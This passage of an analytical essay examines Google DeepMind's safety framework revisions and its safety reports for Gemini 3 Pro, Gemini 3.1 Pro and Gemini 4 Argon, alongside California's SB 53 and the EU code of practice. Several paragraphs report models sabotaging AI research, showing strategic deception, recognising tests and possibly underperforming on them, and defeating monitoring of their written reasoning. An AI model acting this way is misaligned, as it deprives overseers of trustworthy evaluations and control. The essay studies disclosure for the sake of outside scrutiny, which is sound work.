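Google has dropped both numbers from its old definitions. It says it now assesses the additional harm a model might cause in the real world, rather than mainly the model's abilities in isolation. That is sensible, because an attack that becomes ten times cheaper may do little damage if defenders can easily stop it, while a smaller saving on a more destructive attack could matter more.

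However, the new definitions are harder for outsiders to apply. Suppose a model doubles the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. That adds one expected death a year. The attack would be severe, but the increase in expected harm is small, and Google doesn't say which of these "severe scale" refers to. Google also warns that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain because there is little historical data.

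Under a literal reading of the definition for AI research, a model reaches the level only after people have used it to speed up progress, so a developer could not establish before release that a model had reached it.

Google says its judgements now include a safety margin for the limits of its tests, which is a more cautious approach. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model as having reached it and applies safeguards. The wording of version 2.0 allowed such doubt to count against a model for deception, but it was unclear whether the same applied to weapons or hacking.

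### The Gemini 3 Pro report, area by area

Google published its report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and concluded that the model had reached no CCL. Like Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had passed the alert threshold for hacking.

| Area | Main evidence | Does Google say what would set off the alert or reach the CCL? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Experts found minimal help beyond what the web offers | No |
| Hacking | 11 of 12 hard challenges solved, but none of 13 simulated whole attacks | No, though readers can infer something about both |
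| Manipulation | More persuasive than written arguments, but not measurably more than Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |
| AI research | Average score "substantially below" the alert threshold | No |
| Deception | 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges solved | No, and Google says that it has no explicit criteria for accepting the risk |

The evidence on weapons is much better than it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Experts tried to get useful help from the model at each stage of an attack and compared its answers with a summary of what an attacker could find on the internet. The exercise included chemical weapons, which Google had left out of its open-ended questions in spring 2025. The experts found that the model mostly saved time by gathering public information. Its answers to nuclear questions were generally accurate and actionable but contained little that was new.

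Google also drew on preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which the Frontier Model Forum helped fund. Novices did physical laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a control group had only the internet. Google had lacked this comparison when it called Gemini 2.5 Pro's help "incremental". Google writes that the trial and its other tests show no evidence of dangerous uplift, but it gives no figures from the trial, so readers can't tell how large an effect the trial could have detected.

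In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with more than ten weapons evaluations of Claude Opus 4, including a trial on acquiring bioweapons and red-teaming by experts. By November, Google had evidence of both kinds. It still reached its conclusion about weapons through what it calls a "holistic, expert-led decision", and did not describe what findings would have changed that conclusion.

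Google comes closest to stating a rule for the hacking results, where it ties the alert to the hard challenges and the CCL to the simulated attacks. But it doesn't say whether one success out of 13, or seven, would have changed the verdict. It said it hoped to report more about these challenges in the future.

The rise from six hard challenges solved by Gemini 2.5 to 11 also needs careful interpretation. Google now let the model search the web, which it had barred in spring 2025, and ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty. With 200 attempts, a challenge the model solves on 2% of tries would count as solved about 98% of the time. Google discloses that the model solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts. Its experts judged that the model could probably have solved both properly, so Google made the cautious choice and counted them.

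Google had also started to estimate attackers' costs, as Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed. It worked with outside experts to study more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, estimate the cost of each phase, and judge how much of each phase AI might automate. Google says the challenges inform its estimate of how much a model reduces attackers' costs on average. It publishes the challenge scores but not that estimate.

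To test for manipulation, Google ran a study with 610 people. Some talked to a chatbot that Google had told to persuade them, and others read cards with common arguments. Google measured how far their opinions changed and whether they would donate to a cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

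Google concludes that the results "did not near alert thresholds". It calls this area exploratory, so uncertainty about where to set a threshold is understandable. But the study produces a ratio between the chatbot's effect and the cards' effect, which is easy to compare with a published limit. The similarity to Gemini 2.5 Pro can't replace such a limit, because Google had never published a conclusion about that model's manipulation risk under the framework.

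Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two AI research tasks from RE-Bench. Google again argued that a model below the alert threshold for automating AI research couldn't substantially speed up that research. This argument was the main weakness of the 2025 cards in this area.

Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, though it didn't reliably complete complex sabotage. Others found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google's specialists thought severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. Their judgment therefore depends on the same small sets of challenges for which Google has no passing score.

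Google names only one of these testers, Panoplia Laboratories, in its account of their findings. An objection to this omission appears on the page of Zvi Mowshowitz's review.

### How the weapons alert disappeared

Google also used the Gemini 3 Pro report to answer the question it had left open about Deep Think and weapons, writing that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". The passage doesn't describe the analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

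Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the weapons alert threshold, even though it was newer than Deep Think, scored higher on a benchmark for planning cloning experiments, and scored about the same on the virology test. Google says the updated framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", so at least part of the change came from the new definition.

The difference could also have other causes. Deep Think uses more computing power on each answer, so it may have been more useful to the experts than its benchmark scores suggest. The experts who tested Gemini 3 Pro also had a written internet-only answer for each stage, which makes it easier to notice when a model is only repeating public information. If having those answers explains the difference, the August alert may have been a false alarm.

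Google could have separated these explanations by applying the new threshold to Deep Think's old results. That would have shown whether the new definition accounted for the change or Gemini 3 Pro was less helpful to an attacker than Deep Think. Publishing the threshold would have let outsiders follow the change themselves.

### A short card for Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google followed Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by the archive site ConductAtlas, the new model, like Gemini 3 Pro, had reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the CCL, and safeguards remained in place. ConductAtlas takes the alert as a sign that the model was better at hacking than its predecessor, but Gemini 3 Pro had crossed that threshold too. Repeated alerts give little indication of how close each model is to the CCL.

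This model deserved a fuller report on biology because it was the one that outscored every human expert on SecureBio's virology test. Five months after its release, Google DeepMind's list of full safety reports still did not include it.

### What version 3.1 of the framework changed

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of the framework, which is unrelated to the model of the same number, on 17 April 2026. The biggest improvement is that Google DeepMind now says it tests a new frontier model for critical capabilities before its "first external deployment", which it defines as a release to anyone outside Google. Under this rule, the "experimental" label on the March 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have exempted it from testing beforehand. Low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, are exempt.

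The rule for later versions of a model is looser. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google said it would reassess a later version if that version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 adds the condition that Google must believe the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable. This may avoid needless testing, but it lets Google rely on those reasons when deciding whether they need checking.

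Google has also changed how it describes its alert thresholds. In May 2025 it said they were "significantly below" the CCLs, but in the glossary of version 3.1 it says it sets them "marginally earlier". In the invented example with a CCL at 80, moving the alert from 60 to 75 would cut the margin from 20 points to five. A smaller margin can be reasonable if Google tests every new frontier model before release, and the new glossary wording may not reflect a change in practice. But Google doesn't publish numbers for the alert thresholds or the CCLs, so this wording is the only evidence outsiders have about the size of the margin.

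Google can also change an alert threshold after a model crosses it. If Google judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, its response plan may include "updating the alert threshold". Allowing this is reasonable, since a test may turn out to be too easy. But it means that an unpublished threshold gives the public almost no assurance, because Google could raise it and later report that the next model stayed below it.

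Version 3.1 of the framework introduced tracked capability levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. For weapons, this adds an earlier level at which Google must act. For deception, it downgraded an existing Critical Capability Level (CCL), Instrumental Reasoning 1, to a tracked level with almost exactly the same definition. Google must make a safety case for a model at a CCL, but for a model at a tracked level it only has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards.

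Google reasons that misalignment risk only begins at this level and becomes severe when a model is also very good at AI research. Google also promises regular assessments of models at the tracked level, including when its own staff use them for sensitive work such as building security systems. That covers internal use better than the 2025 documents did. But version 3.1 has no replacement for Instrumental Reasoning 2, the level at which a model could undermine control even while people monitored its reasoning.

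The disclosure clause is essentially the same as in version 2.0 and still covers disclosure to governments, not the public. Google reviews the framework and its own compliance at least once a year but sends the results to internal bodies rather than publishing them. Google's own rules therefore still don't require its longer public reports.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google first gave a group of trusted cybersecurity specialists access because of the model's hacking abilities, with paying customers to follow. Google also said then that it was taking part in a voluntary US government process for access to models before release. In 2025, it had named a government tester of Gemini 2.5 only after the lawmakers complained.

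Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, so the trusted users had the model before the public had the report. On 13 October, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach on its blog in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. This sequence is much better than that of March 2025.

The report runs to 217 pages and comes with a 14-page model card. It has sections on several subjects that critics had found missing from the earlier documents:

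- how Google tried to bring out the model's full ability
- whether the model recognised the weapons tests as tests or underperformed on purpose
- how well the safeguards against weapons and hacking misuse resist jailbreaks
- how far AI had automated research inside Google DeepMind

The last of these gives direct evidence of whether AI was speeding up research, which RE-Bench could not. Google looked at its own work and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that AI was automating some parts while people remained involved.

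Google's main finding is less reassuring than any it had published before. In the summary, Google says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three levels: the hacking CCL, the weapons CCL as it applies to biology, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. "Unmitigated" means without the safeguards Google has added.

"Cannot rule out … approaching" could mean that the model is approaching a CCL or that it may already have reached one. A model that is approaching a CCL has normally set off an alert, while one that may have reached it needs protections suited to that level. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reads the phrase as meaning that the model is "potentially crossing key thresholds" and calls the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

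Mowshowitz welcomes the report's length but finds it frustrating, because it often gives scores without any way to tell what they mean. Stein-Perlman had made the same complaint about the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 16 months earlier. Mowshowitz also accuses Google of changing which older models it compares Argon with so that Argon always comes out ahead.

He sees a wider move among developers towards "holistic" assessment, in which a company runs many tests and then forms an overall judgement. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He thinks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have made reasonable decisions so far, but that "no one is willing to commit to anything". *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of eight release documents from four developers, similarly notes that the evidence most important to a decision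 may stay inside the company.

Fixed thresholds would not solve every problem with Argon. Mowshowitz reports that the model recognises tests far more often than earlier models did, and that it is unclear how much this affects the results. A low score may reflect how the model behaves when it detects a test. He also reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. That ability is close to the subject of Instrumental Reasoning 2, the level Google dropped in April.

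### What the law now requires

Some of Google's reporting is now required by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

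A three-week delay like the one in 2025 would now be hard to defend. The law exempts access that a developer gives mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company might still try to claim the exemption by labeling a model "experimental". That argument would be weak for a model anyone could use through a public website, but stronger for Argon's release to its first group of trusted users.

SB 53 does not require rule-out criteria. A developer must explain its approach to thresholds, but it can do so in general terms and withhold details to protect trade secrets or security. The duty to follow a published framework may even discourage precision, because a company that commits to a number can break the law by ignoring it.

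The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to what the critics want. The EU published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Google signed it. Its safety chapter requires a developer to report why it considers a model's risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and under which foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues found no statement very similar to the last item in any of the three reports they graded.

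However, the developer sends this report to the EU's AI Office, not to the public, and has to publish a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore be able to read what would change Google's assessment of a model, while outside researchers still have to guess.
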